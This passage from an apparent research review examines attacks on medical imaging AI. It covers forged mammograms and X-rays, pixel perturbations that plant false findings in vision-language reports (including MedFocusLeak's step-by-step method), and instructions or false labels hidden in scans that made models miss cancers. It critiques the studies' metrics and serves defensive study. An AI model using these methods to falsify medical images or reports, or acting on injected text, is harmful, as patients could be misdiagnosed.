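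The attack may therefore have altered what the picture shows in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, which would make those images forgeries rather than adversarial examples. If an attack removes the visible signs of an effusion, the patient still has the effusion, so the tampering is just as dangerous, and perhaps more so because the radiologist may miss it too. But if a classifier then reports no effusion, that result doesn't support Pal and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier relies on details that mean nothing to a doctor. To support it, they would need to recalculate the results without the images whose reading changed.

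The paper's selection of images is also a problem. Like Curl and colleagues, Pal and colleagues judge success against the true label, so X-rays that the classifier already got wrong can count as successes. They also say they kept the successful images for evaluation. If the atelectasis results covered only those images, every diseased X-ray would score 0.5 or less and every healthy one more than 0.5, so the AUROC would be exactly 0. The published values of 0.389 to 0.565 must therefore include failed attacks or come from a different classifier. The paper does not give a success rate, so it does not show how often an attacker could make the AI's answer wrong while leaving the human reader's answer unchanged.

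Garbled text might also give the attack away. When Chambon and colleagues rebuilt X-rays with Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, small text printed in the corner of the picture became unreadable in almost every case. An attacker could remove this clue by pasting the original text back into the picture. A radiologist who read 100 of the rebuilt X-rays rated them 4.51 out of 5 on average and found the diagnostic features well preserved in almost all of them, but some wires and implanted devices were blurred.

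### New X-rays from edited reports

CoRPA, the method that Rafferty and colleagues used to compare seven networks, starts from the written report instead of the image. With a radiologist's help, they reduced the language of chest X-ray reports to 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule", "consolidation" and "enlarged heart". Each concept belongs to one of six labels: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumonia or pneumothorax. A program records which concepts a report contains, changes some of them at random and edits the sentences to match.

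Rafferty and colleagues generated four images for each of 3,590 test cases. A program first edited the case's report, either staying within the same disease or adding a second one. For example, if a report described a pleural effusion and mentioned fluid, the program might replace the sentence about fluid with one about a meniscus sign, the curved upper edge that fluid forms against the chest wall. To add a second disease, it might insert a sentence about infection. A version of Stable Diffusion further trained on chest X-rays then drew a new image from the edited report.

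CoRPA's generator receives only text, so the new image does not show the patient's own chest. The method is black-box only in the sense that it makes no use of the classifier, so it never searches for an image that will mislead one. CoRPA is therefore closer to a test on fabricated X-rays than to an attack on a patient's image.

For edits that added a second disease, the networks' error rate was 88.2%, close to the 93.3% expected from ranking the six labels at random. Six labels form 15 possible pairs, and only one of them was the required top two.

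The top-two rule is especially odd for healthy patients, because every edit to their reports added a disease. To get one of the resulting images right, a network had to rank both "healthy" and the new disease in its top two, although a patient with pneumonia, for example, is not healthy. Healthy patients made up 1,620 of the test cases, and by calculation these cases produced 56% of the two-disease images.

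The 47.3% error rate for edits within the same disease is less worrying because the networks were already weak at detecting cancer on real X-rays, with an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.74. Rafferty and colleagues also did not have a radiologist check that the new images showed the intended disease.

Another editing tool shows why that check matters. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a related generator to add diseases to real chest X-rays, and two doctors read the results. About 93% of the edited images looked realistic. The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight diseases, but in only 70% for lung nodules. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other diseases, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lung tissue.

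If CoRPA's generator behaves similarly, some of the networks' apparent errors may be correct descriptions of faulty images. A network that reported an enlarged heart in an image meant to show only an effusion would count as fooled, even if the image really did show an enlarged heart. The same problem complicates Cooke and colleagues' finding that adding a single disease also raised existing classifiers' scores for other diseases. They attribute this to the classifiers using one disease as a sign of another, but some of the rise could come from findings that the generator really did add.

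### Adding and removing tumours in mammograms

Researchers have shown human readers mammograms that were altered to change the diagnosis. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from mammograms that showed cancer. A GAN trains one network to make fake images and another to tell them from real ones.

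The classifier had correctly identified 44 cancers. After the GAN removed them, it classified 42 of the 44 images (95.5%) as negative. Inserting cancer worked less often, on 209 of 319 normal images (65.5%). Overall, the classifier's output changed on 69.1% of the images it had first classified correctly. These images are forgeries too, because the GAN changed the visible signs of disease. The classifier's output mostly matched the altered signs, so better accuracy would not protect a classifier against this kind of tampering.

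Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast radiologists to judge whether images were real. In one session, half of the 436 images were fake. The radiologists later studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between them, and repeated the test on new images. The table also shows how many real images each radiologist did not identify as real, because a radiologist who called every image fake would catch all the fakes.

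| Years in breast imaging | Fakes spotted, before training | Real images doubted, before training | Fakes spotted, after training | Real images doubted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

The published range of 29% to 71% does not show how much the radiologists differed in skill. The radiologist with 12 years' experience spotted only 35% of the fakes but accepted every real image. The least experienced spotted 44% but doubted real images almost as often, which is little better than guessing. Training clearly helped only one of the five. Two radiologists doubted more real images afterwards, and the least experienced became worse at spotting fakes.

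Images with the cancer removed are probably the most dangerous, since they could delay treatment. Before training, the radiologists spotted between 24% and 68% of them. The study does not show how many cancers they would have missed, because they were asked whether an image was real, not whether the patient had cancer. That question probably made them more suspicious than on an ordinary working day. However, a hospital radiologist can consult earlier mammograms and the patient's notes, which might reveal that a known tumour had vanished.

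### Spotting wholly synthetic X-rays

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study, published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026, in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half real and half fabricated. Some of the X-rays showed various body regions, with fakes made by ChatGPT. The rest were chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers developed for chest images.

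The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on this set and from 62% to 78% on the chest X-rays from RoentGen. Experience made no measurable difference to accuracy.

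AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar detection rate in another study, which used CT, MRI and X-ray images generated by a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion.

The medical findings in the fakes were also convincing. JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, reports that the radiologists in the *Radiology* study identified clinical findings with about 92% accuracy in both real and fake images. A fabricated fracture could therefore support a false injury claim. It would be less useful for changing an existing patient's care, because the forger would have to replace an X-ray in that patient's record with a picture of someone else's body.

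Wang and colleagues compared chest X-rays generated from text alone with ones generated from a real image. For the second kind, they gave the generator a normal X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age and prompted it to add a disease. Four radiologists then judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays one at a time, without knowing what proportion were real.

The radiologists spotted 56.1% of the synthetic images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. That second rate fell to 30.2% for images from the better of the two generators, an OpenAI model. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. When real and synthetic images count equally, their overall accuracy was 68.7%, within the range for chest X-rays in the *Radiology* study. For images based on a real X-ray, the radiologists agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance,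 so different radiologists were catching different fakes.

The clues that RSNA lists help explain the gap. Fabricated X-rays tend to show overly smooth bones, overly straight spines and overly symmetrical lungs. A generator that starts from a real X-ray can keep that person's natural irregularities, so a radiologist who looks for these signs may still miss an altered image. Comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays should expose many fabricated images, because the ribs and heart would not match. It may be less useful for altered images, because real disease can also appear as a single new abnormality on an otherwise unchanged chest.

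## How can altered pixels put false findings in a generated report?

An attack on a classifier can only raise or lower its scores. A vision-language model (VLM) produces free text, so an attack on one could make the report describe a nodule that isn't there, place a right-sided effusion on the left, or change "no pneumothorax" to "a small pneumothorax". The false sentence will usually be fluent, because the attack does not alter the part of the model that produces language.

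### From pixels to words

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical VLM into three parts. The *image encoder* turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel X-ray split into patches 14 pixels wide gives 256 lists. The *projector*, a second network, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The *language model* then produces the report word by word.

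The language model gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the image, the prompt and the words so far. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose that for a healthy patient the words of "There is a pneumothorax" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02. The sentence then has a probability of 0.054%, partly because the model nearly always follows "There is" with "no". If altered pixels raise the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.7, the sentence's probability rises to about 23%.

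Each word also affects the ones after it, so once a report contains "a pneumothorax", the model may add a size and side, although the attacker specified neither.

### Making a chosen sentence more likely

An attacker changes a classifier's diagnosis by increasing the loss for the correct label, but plants a sentence in a report by reducing the loss for that sentence. This loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the sentence's words. In the example above, it falls from 7.5 to 1.5, entirely because "a" and "pneumothorax" become more probable. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel and then use PGD as before.

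Such an *end-to-end* attack needs the complete model and a lot of computation. An *encoder-based* attack needs only a public image encoder, often a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker changes the pixels until the numbers the encoder produces are further from those for the original picture, or closer to those for another picture the attacker has chosen. This works on an unknown VLM only if the changes also affect that model's own encoder and the effect carries through the projector and language model into the text.

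Neither step is certain. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to different models. They measured overlap by dividing the area two selections shared by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.156 for one pair of encoders, 0.095 for another, and 0.112 for an encoder and the VLM LLaVA. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so the models hardly agreed on which parts of an image mattered.

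### MedFocusLeak: changing the background

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, developed an encoder-based attack for medical images called MedFocusLeak. The attacker cannot inspect the target model and does not need to query it. The attack has five main steps:

1. GPT-4 makes a few small edits to the correct findings, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate".
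2. A program writes the false findings on a blank white picture. It then adjusts the picture and the wording in turn to strengthen their effect on substitute models.
3. MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, marks the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attack selects the ten largest square areas outside it.
4. PGD changes pixels only inside those squares, by up to 16 grey levels. Over 300 steps, it makes random crops of the medical image resemble crops of the target picture, as measured by four versions of CLIP.
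5. An extra term in the loss shifts the model's *attention*, the weights that set how much each patch contributes to the output, from the diagnostic region to the altered squares.

If *F* is the total attention on the diagnostic region and *B* the total on the altered squares, the extra term is log *F* − log *B*. It equals 1.39 when *F* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.2, and −1.39 when the two values are swapped, so minimising it shifts attention from the diagnostic region to the altered squares in the background. Removing this step lowered the attack's score for misleading text, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.74 to 0.55 on the open model QwenVL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

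The false findings are not meant to be readable in the finished image, unlike the written instructions that some other attacks place in a picture. Ghosh and colleagues describe an attack on both image and text, but in their tests they used the edited text only to help construct the altered image, and they gave the target model the same prompt each time.

MedFocusLeak's choice of background areas is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the background transfer poorly, and so concentrated theirs on the objects that a caption describes. The difference may come from the attacks' goals. Zhang and colleagues aimed to destroy the evidence for the original description, whereas MedFocusLeak is designed to add competing content, which an otherwise uninformative area can hold.

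It is also doubtful that much of a chest X-ray can be called "background". Areas outside the lungs and heart can show a broken collarbone or the tip of a feeding tube, so changes there may mislead a human reader.

### What MedFocusLeak did to chest X-ray reports

Ghosh and colleagues used 1,000 images from several kinds of scan, taking the chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They measured misleading text with *MTR*, for which GPT-4 compares the target model's text before and after the attack and gives a score from 0 to 1. They instructed GPT-4 to give a high score for a plausible change to a diagnostic detail, such as "mild" becoming "severe", and a score near 0 if the new text describes another kind of scan or adds unrelated findings.

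A second measure, *AvgSim*, uses a medical version of CLIP to score how similar the original and altered images are, where 1 means identical. *MAS* combines the two measures, and in the chest X-ray results below it equals MTR multiplied by AvgSim. MedFocusLeak's AvgSim in those results was 0.85.

| Target model | MedFocusLeak, MTR | Best older attack, MTR | MedFocusLeak, MAS | Best older attack, MAS |
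|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| InternVL-8B (general, open) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| QwenVL-7B (general, open) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

MedFocusLeak scored highest on every model. Medical training gave no consistent protection, since the two medical models were the most and least affected. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes Gemini and MedVLM-R1 more resistant. But the models also differ in size, training and image encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

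The 0.46 for GPT-5 is an average of GPT-4's ratings of how much the text changed, not the share of reports that became false. GPT-4's instructions assign 0.4–0.6 to an ambiguous or very minor change, and 0.2–0.3 to a text whose diagnostic details have not changed at all. An attack that did nothing could therefore average 0.2–0.3. Four of the five older attacks scored between 0.31 and 0.37 on GPT-5, which may be little better than no attack. MedFocusLeak's effect on the three most resistant models is probably real but smaller than it looks from the scores. Scoring pairs of unattacked answers from the same model would have shown what score to expect without an attack.

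An attack can also score low because it went badly wrong. The fifth older attack, FOA-Attack, scored only 0.08 on GPT-5, below the range that indicates no change. It probably made GPT-5 describe something irrelevant, which a doctor would notice.

Any plausible change raises MTR, so the score does not show whether the false detail that GPT-4 chose in the first step appeared in the final report. GPT-4 also compares the attacked text with the model's own earlier answer, not with a radiologist's report, so an attack that corrected a wrong answer could still raise the score.

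Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent or unexplained. According to the text, MedFocusLeak's overall MAS on GPT-5 was 0.408, nearly double the best older result of 0.225, but the results table gives 0.33 for one older attack, which would make the improvement about a quarter. The paper also defines MAS as a geometric mean, but under that definition GPT-5's score of 0.39 on chest X-rays would be 0.63. One table of further tests appears to use that definition, so its values are not comparable with the others. Two columns of the ultrasound results, but none of the chest X-ray columns, are labelled "predicted" without explanation.

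The claim that the changes are imperceptible is also too strong. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the altered images from all scan types on a five-point scale, where 3 means noticeable but still readable and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. MedFocusLeak's images averaged 3.5. The interns rated its effect on the text 3.94 out of 5. Reducing the limit on pixel changes from 16 grey levels to 4 raised image similarity to 0.92 but lowered MTR on Gemini from 0.48 to 0.33, close to the range for no change.

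In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, the models had to choose a diagnosis, and any wrong choice counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for BioMedLlama-Vision. As in several classifier studies, this figure means little without the model's error rate before the attack.

### False findings from GPT-4.1

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-4.1, using 100 chest X-rays divided evenly among normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. The prompt asked for one of these four diagnoses, a confidence level and a short description of the findings. They prepared the images without querying GPT-4.1 and reported a success rate of 61%.

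In the example Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4.1 correctly diagnosed lung opacity in the original X-ray and described areas of possible consolidation. After the attack, it diagnosed COVID-19 with high confidence and described "ground-glass opacities", a hazy pattern typical of that disease, mostly in the outer and lower lungs. It also reported no focal consolidation. The description had changed to fit the false diagnosis, which would make the error more convincing to a doctor who read only the text. However, the researchers acknowledge that lung opacity and COVID-19 are hard to tell apart, so this mistake is less striking than inventing disease in a healthy chest.

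The researchers counted a misdiagnosis as a successful attack but did not report GPT-4.1's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays. Some of the 61% may therefore be errors the model would have made anyway. A program that guessed at random among the four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time.

The perturbation budget is also less strict than the stated 8 grey levels per pixel suggests, because that figure is an average in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Every pixel can change by at least 1.6 grey levels, and the attack distributes the rest of the budget according to how relevant each area is to a caption. If all of the relevance fell evenly on one-fifth of the image, pixels there could change by about 34 grey levels.

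Models newer than GPT-4.1 are also vulnerable. On everyday photographs, a stronger version of the same attack, built on three CLIP models, changed GPT-5.4's captions in 81.7% of cases, according to an AI judge. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports success rates of 53% to 77% for its best transfer attack on six recent open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, also on non-medical images. Current general-purpose models are therefore probably still vulnerable on X-rays too, but we can't estimate from these results how often an attack would succeed there.

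### Attacks that change answers, not reports

More experiments have targeted medical question answering than report drafting. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* tests a black-box attack on Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B and on Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The attacker can see the model's scores for the next word but not its weights.

"Zero-order" means that the attack estimates a direction from scores instead of calculating a gradient. In the basic form, a program adds a faint pattern to the image and records the correct answer's score, then subtracts the same pattern and records the score again. If the scores are 0.62 and 0.58, subtracting the pattern gives the correct answer a lower score, so the program moves the image in that direction and tries another pattern. The study uses smooth, broad patterns because there are far fewer of them to search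 than independent changes to every pixel.

The attack changed more than 40% of the multiple-choice answers that the models had got right. Counting only those answers avoids the missing-baseline problem in the tests above. The figure combines radiology, pathology and heart tracings (electrocardiograms), with no separate result for chest X-rays. Attacks that could change only brightness worked less well than attacks on colour images, so the average may overstate the danger for grey-scale X-rays.

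A multiple-choice answer is also easier to attack than a report because the attacker needs to change only one letter, whereas a false finding usually takes several words. The difference is smaller when the report depends on a single word such as "no", because once the attacker changes that word, the language model can complete the false sentence.

Someone who tampers with a stored X-ray won't know what a doctor will later ask the AI about it. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, therefore looked for image changes that work with many questions. Their method alters the numerical form of the prompt to make the attack fail, while altering the image so that the attack still succeeds. It adjusts the image's *frequencies*, which range from broad variations in brightness to fine texture, rather than individual pixels.

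SPARTA's average success rate was 67% across three medical VLMs and four question-answering datasets, compared with 62% for the baseline attack. The gain is modest, and the averages do not separate chest X-rays from other images. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models* (Hanif, 2025) describes the method as optimising the image against the target model's own adjustable text context. This ordinarily requires gradients, so SPARTA is best understood as a white-box attack whose image changes transfer between questions, not between unknown models.

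### Omitted and invented findings in CT reports

The most direct attack on report generators used chest CT scans. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) altered both the scan and the text prompt that guides the generator, aiming to cause errors that could harm a patient. On two generators, they were able to remove serious findings, such as nodules or lesions, from reports and to add false ones. These errors could delay a cancer diagnosis if a nodule is left out, or lead to an unnecessary biopsy if one is invented.

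These goals are much closer to what a real attacker would want than a lower average score is. But the attacker has to control the prompt as well as the scan, and a commercial drafting tool may use a fixed prompt that only its supplier can change. A CT scan also consists of many slices, which gives the attacker far more pixels to alter than a single chest X-ray does. The result shows that report generators can fail in this way, but an X-ray drafting tool might not fail as easily.

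Few equivalent tests exist for chest X-rays. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes research on attacks against chest X-ray AI as comparatively limited, although it cites a review that found weaknesses in both radiology report generators and classifiers. MedFocusLeak and the GPT-4.1 test come closest, but neither included a count of the specific findings the attack added and removed. No published experiment appears to have included one for a licensed drafting product such as M4CXR.

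Several related studies tested other targets or outcomes. Rafferty and colleagues edited reports to generate new X-rays, which they used to attack classifiers. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* tests models that take an X-ray together with its written report and output a label. Accuracy stayed high under moderate FGSM attacks and fell sharply only under large perturbations for some designs. This is weak evidence that report-drafting tools are robust, because the written report often reveals the correct label, and a drafting tool has no report to read. *Medusa* (2025) uses pixel changes to make an assistant retrieve the wrong records.

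*VSF-Med* (2025) gives an example in which the image changes did not target a particular error. Hiding a message in the pixels of a chest X-ray changed the medical model LLaVA-Med's answer about the position of a tube from the lower oesophagus to the vaguer "right hemithorax", the right half of the chest. A doctor who relied on the new answer might not realise that the tube was in the digestive tract. One example cannot show how often this happens, or whether an equally small random change would have had the same effect.

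### How researchers score a false report

A report has no single correct wording, so researchers need a way to compare a generated report with a radiologist's. The oldest measures count shared words. *BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, checks how many sequences of one to four words in the generated report also occur in the radiologist's, and penalises generated reports that are too short.

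A generated report can contain a false finding and still score high on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences it shares with a reference report. Suppose the reference is "The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion." If an attack removes only the word "no", the generated report describes an effusion in a healthy patient. All 14 of its words occur in the reference, as do 12 of its 13 two-word sequences, 10 of its 12 three-word sequences and 9 of its 11 four-word sequences. Ignoring punctuation, its BLEU score is 0.83 out of 1. "Normal cardiac size. Clear lungs. No effusion." has the same meaning as the reference but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with it.

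*CT-FineBench (2026)* uses this weakness to test measures of report quality. It prompts a language model to change details such as the position, size and severity of findings in a CT report while keeping the wording as similar as possible. A useful measure should give the altered report a low score.

Measures based on findings handle negations such as "no" better. Software extracts the findings from the reference and generated reports and calculates F1, as for a classifier. If the reference lists an effusion and an enlarged heart, and the generated report lists an effusion and a pneumothorax, there is one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so F1 is 0.5. Common findings can still dominate a combined score. If a test set contains 20 pneumothoraces and 980 other findings, an attack that removes every pneumothorax from otherwise correct reports lowers F1 only from 1 to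 0.99.

*RadGraph F1* compares reports in more detail. A program marks each body part and observation in a report, records whether the observation is present, absent or uncertain, and links related terms. The metric can therefore distinguish "small right effusion" from "small left effusion". But a harmless difference can count as much as a dangerous one. If the program extracts seven terms from the example report, and only the status of "effusion" changes from absent to present, six of the seven still match.

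Generated reports score low even without an attack. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) compares nine models on MIMIC-CXR. GPT-5 scored 0.090 on BLEU and 0.140 on RadGraph F1, while the best model, MedVERSA, scored 0.209 and 0.273. A radiologist's own report with one crucial "no" removed would score well above both models on BLEU. A small drop in these averages after an attack is therefore weak evidence about patient safety.

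A language model can also evaluate the reports, as in the MedFocusLeak experiment. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) presents such a measure for chest X-ray reports. It takes account of the patient's age, the reason for the X-ray and clinical guidelines, and it separates false findings from missing ones. It also prevents normal or unimportant findings from dominating the score. This measure suits attack experiments better than a general score for how much a text has changed, but radiologists would still need to check the model's evaluations. Radiologists will not always agree, because reports on the same examination can differ in clinically meaningful ways even without an attack (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026, *RADAR*).

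Even a perfect measure of false findings can't show how many an attack caused without a score from before the attack. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five of six leading VLMs produced false findings on unaltered, normal chest X-rays, with near-perfect confidence. In the same study, longer answers carried a higher risk of errors, so an attack that only made reports longer might add false findings that the attacker hadn't chosen.

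## How can misleading text change an assistant's answer?

Ordinary words can mislead a VLM without the heavy calculation that the pixel attacks in the previous section require. An attacker can print a sentence on the X-ray or add one to the patient's notes, and an honest mistake in the notes can do the same harm.

### Why a model may confuse data with instructions

A VLM's language model receives the developer's instructions, the doctor's question, any notes about the patient and the lists of numbers that represent the image as one sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority over others, but nothing in the design enforces this priority. If the image contains readable words, their meaning can reach the language model, which may act on them as if the doctor had typed them.

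In a *prompt injection*, someone adds text to the model's input that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order, printed faintly on the scan, to overlook a tumour. Misleading context is false or outdated information in the patient's history, rather than an instruction, that the model incorporates into its answer. A handwritten label or hospital logo can also change the answer as an instruction would, even though nobody meant it as one.

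Researchers do not always distinguish false statements from commands. Several tests described as prompt injection used only false statements. A filter that looked only for commands would miss a false statement such as "no pneumothorax".

### Instructions and false statements inside medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attacks on four general-purpose models. They used 18 images, each showing a confirmed cancer. Three images came from each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides, and none were chest X-rays. Each black-box attack was an instruction to ignore the cancer, placed in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it.

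| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny letters misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as much as large, clear ones. Faint letters apparently had no effect on Claude 3 Opus, which missed 14% of cancers when they were present, fewer than without an attack. These comparisons are imprecise because all the attacks were variations on the same 18 images. Since every image showed a cancer, the experiment could not test whether text can also make a model report disease in a healthy patient.

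Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, found that misleading text in a scan can make models report tumours that are not there. They asked ten models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. On unaltered scans, the median false-alarm rate was about 41%. When they embedded a visible radiology report in the images, all ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan. Text that human reviewers could not see raised the median false-alarm rate to 84%.

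The same weakness appears in newer models and in video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put a false caption about bleeding on clips of operations. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 42% on ten clips with bleeding, and from 70% to 3% on ten clips without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to 77% on the clips with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on those without it.

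In a further test, the surgical team had the models assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false caption corrupted these assessments too. If a chest X-ray assistant behaved the same way, its description of the lungs would be consistent with its false conclusion, as GPT-4.1's was under a pixel attack.

### Would hidden text work on a chest X-ray?

A model that can read words on a brain scan can probably read them on a chest X-ray. But the error rates above do not apply to chest X-rays, because they depend on the model, the task and whether the letters are still legible when they reach the image encoder.

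To measure legibility, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, printed false diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions and checked how far the encoders' output shifted towards the meaning of the text. The shift rose sharply once the letters were between 6 and 10 pixels high at the encoder's input. A meaningless overlay of the same size and contrast had no detectable effect, so the words mattered and not just the covered skin.

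If an encoder takes images 224 pixels high, letters on an X-ray 3,000 pixels high must be about 107 pixels tall to remain 8 pixels tall after the image is shrunk. To hide letters that large, an attacker would need a shade very close to the background, and a radiologist who raised the contrast might still see them. A model that accepted images 896 pixels high could read letters about 27 pixels tall on the same X-ray. Cropping an image before shrinking it also helps the attacker, because the text stays larger. In one example from the skin study, the text was 2.6 pixels high when the whole photograph was shrunk, but 9.1 pixels high when the lesion was cut out first.

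Chest X-rays also contain text that a model should read, such as the "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side. *Dyslexify* (2025) compared two medical image-and-text models, one for X-rays and one for skin lesions. Signs of text were easier to detect in the X-ray model's internal numbers, perhaps because side markers are common in its training images. A model trained on X-rays may therefore be more sensitive to injected words, although the comparison covers only two models. Teaching it to ignore all text would be a poor remedy because it could then confuse left and right.

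### Marks that nobody meant as instructions

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked at least 100 cases at each of five German institutions and found a marked slide in 30% of cases on average. They then gave three vision-language models tissue images with a correct label, a false label or no label. All three models scored 0% with false labels, compared with 84% to 100% with correct ones.

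Even a hospital logo changed the models' answers. The researchers invented two hospitals, one for ovarian and one for prostate cancer, and added their logos to tissue slides of both cancers. Without a logo, the models identified 18% to 43% of the cancers. The matching logo raised this to 90–100%, and the wrong logo lowered it to 0–9%. A logo is evidence, since a prostate cancer centre mostly handles prostate tissue, but the models should not give it more weight than the tissue itself.

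Chest X-rays rarely carry a written diagnosis, so a side marker or a "portable" label should do less harm than a pathologist's note. But radiologists sometimes add arrows, and a recent chest X-ray benchmark tested those along with several kinds of text.

### Misleading notes and earlier reports

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) started from 240 MIMIC-CXR cases. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the current X-ray and chose a plausible false finding. The researchers combined the X-ray with up to five kinds of extra information, each in a reliable and a misleading version. Including the X-rays shown alone, this made 2,522 test items.

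Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion and the chosen false finding is a pneumothorax. The reliable version of the earlier report is the patient's own. In the misleading version, the radiologist has rewritten that report to describe a pneumothorax but kept details such as the side and severity. A model that relies on all context will do well with the reliable version and badly with the misleading one, while a model that doesn't use any of it will do equally well with both.

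Lee and colleagues had ten VLMs choose one of 12 answers for each item. For each model, they took the cases it had answered correctly from the X-ray alone and counted how many it got wrong once they added the extra information. They then averaged the results across the ten models.

| Extra information | Correct answers lost, reliable version | Correct answers lost, misleading version | Share of errors in the misleading version that named the false finding |
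|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray (misleading version: another patient's) | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The reliable versions are an essential control. A misleading reason for the X-ray seems to overturn nearly half of the correct answers, but a truthful one overturned almost a third, so the false content accounts for about 14 percentage points. It accounts for about 33 points with earlier reports and 65 with preliminary notes. Some losses in the reliable versions may be reasonable, since a genuine earlier report can describe a condition that has since changed.

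Misleading text also influenced which mistake the models made. An error chosen at random from the 11 wrong options would name the false finding 9% of the time. Across all models, 74.6% of errors after misleading text named the false finding, compared with 17.6% after misleading images. An attacker who wants a particular false diagnosis would therefore do better with misleading text than with misleading images. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the researchers did not test whether the models could recognise the false finding in the misleading images.

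The benchmark's main weakness is that the models read the X-rays poorly. Their accuracy from the image alone was between 8.3% and 35.8%, and guessing among the 12 options would give 8.3%. Llama 3.2 got 20 of the 240 cases right, exactly the number expected from guessing, so its correct answers were probably luck and almost any change to the prompt could overturn them. Lucky answers inflate the losses in accuracy in both versions, but they do not explain the shift towards the false finding, which was just as strong when Lee and colleagues left out the models with less than 20% accuracy.

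GPT-5.5 answered 73 of 240 cases (30.4%) correctly from the image alone. In a rerun with a misleading preliminary note, it got 56 of those 73 wrong. Across all 240 cases, its accuracy rose to 70.8% with a correct note and fell to 10.8% with a misleading one. A misleading reason for the X-ray lowered it only to 27.9%. False claims about the image evidently mislead this model much more than a false account of why the patient came.

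The models had to answer with a single letter and could not say that the note and the image disagreed. A tool that drafts a full report might do better or worse. The three commercial models, which the researchers queried in May 2026, also ran at minimal reasoning effort. Telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the image when the two conflicted reduced the number of overturned answers, so part of the problem is how the developer words the task.

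### A report from the wrong patient

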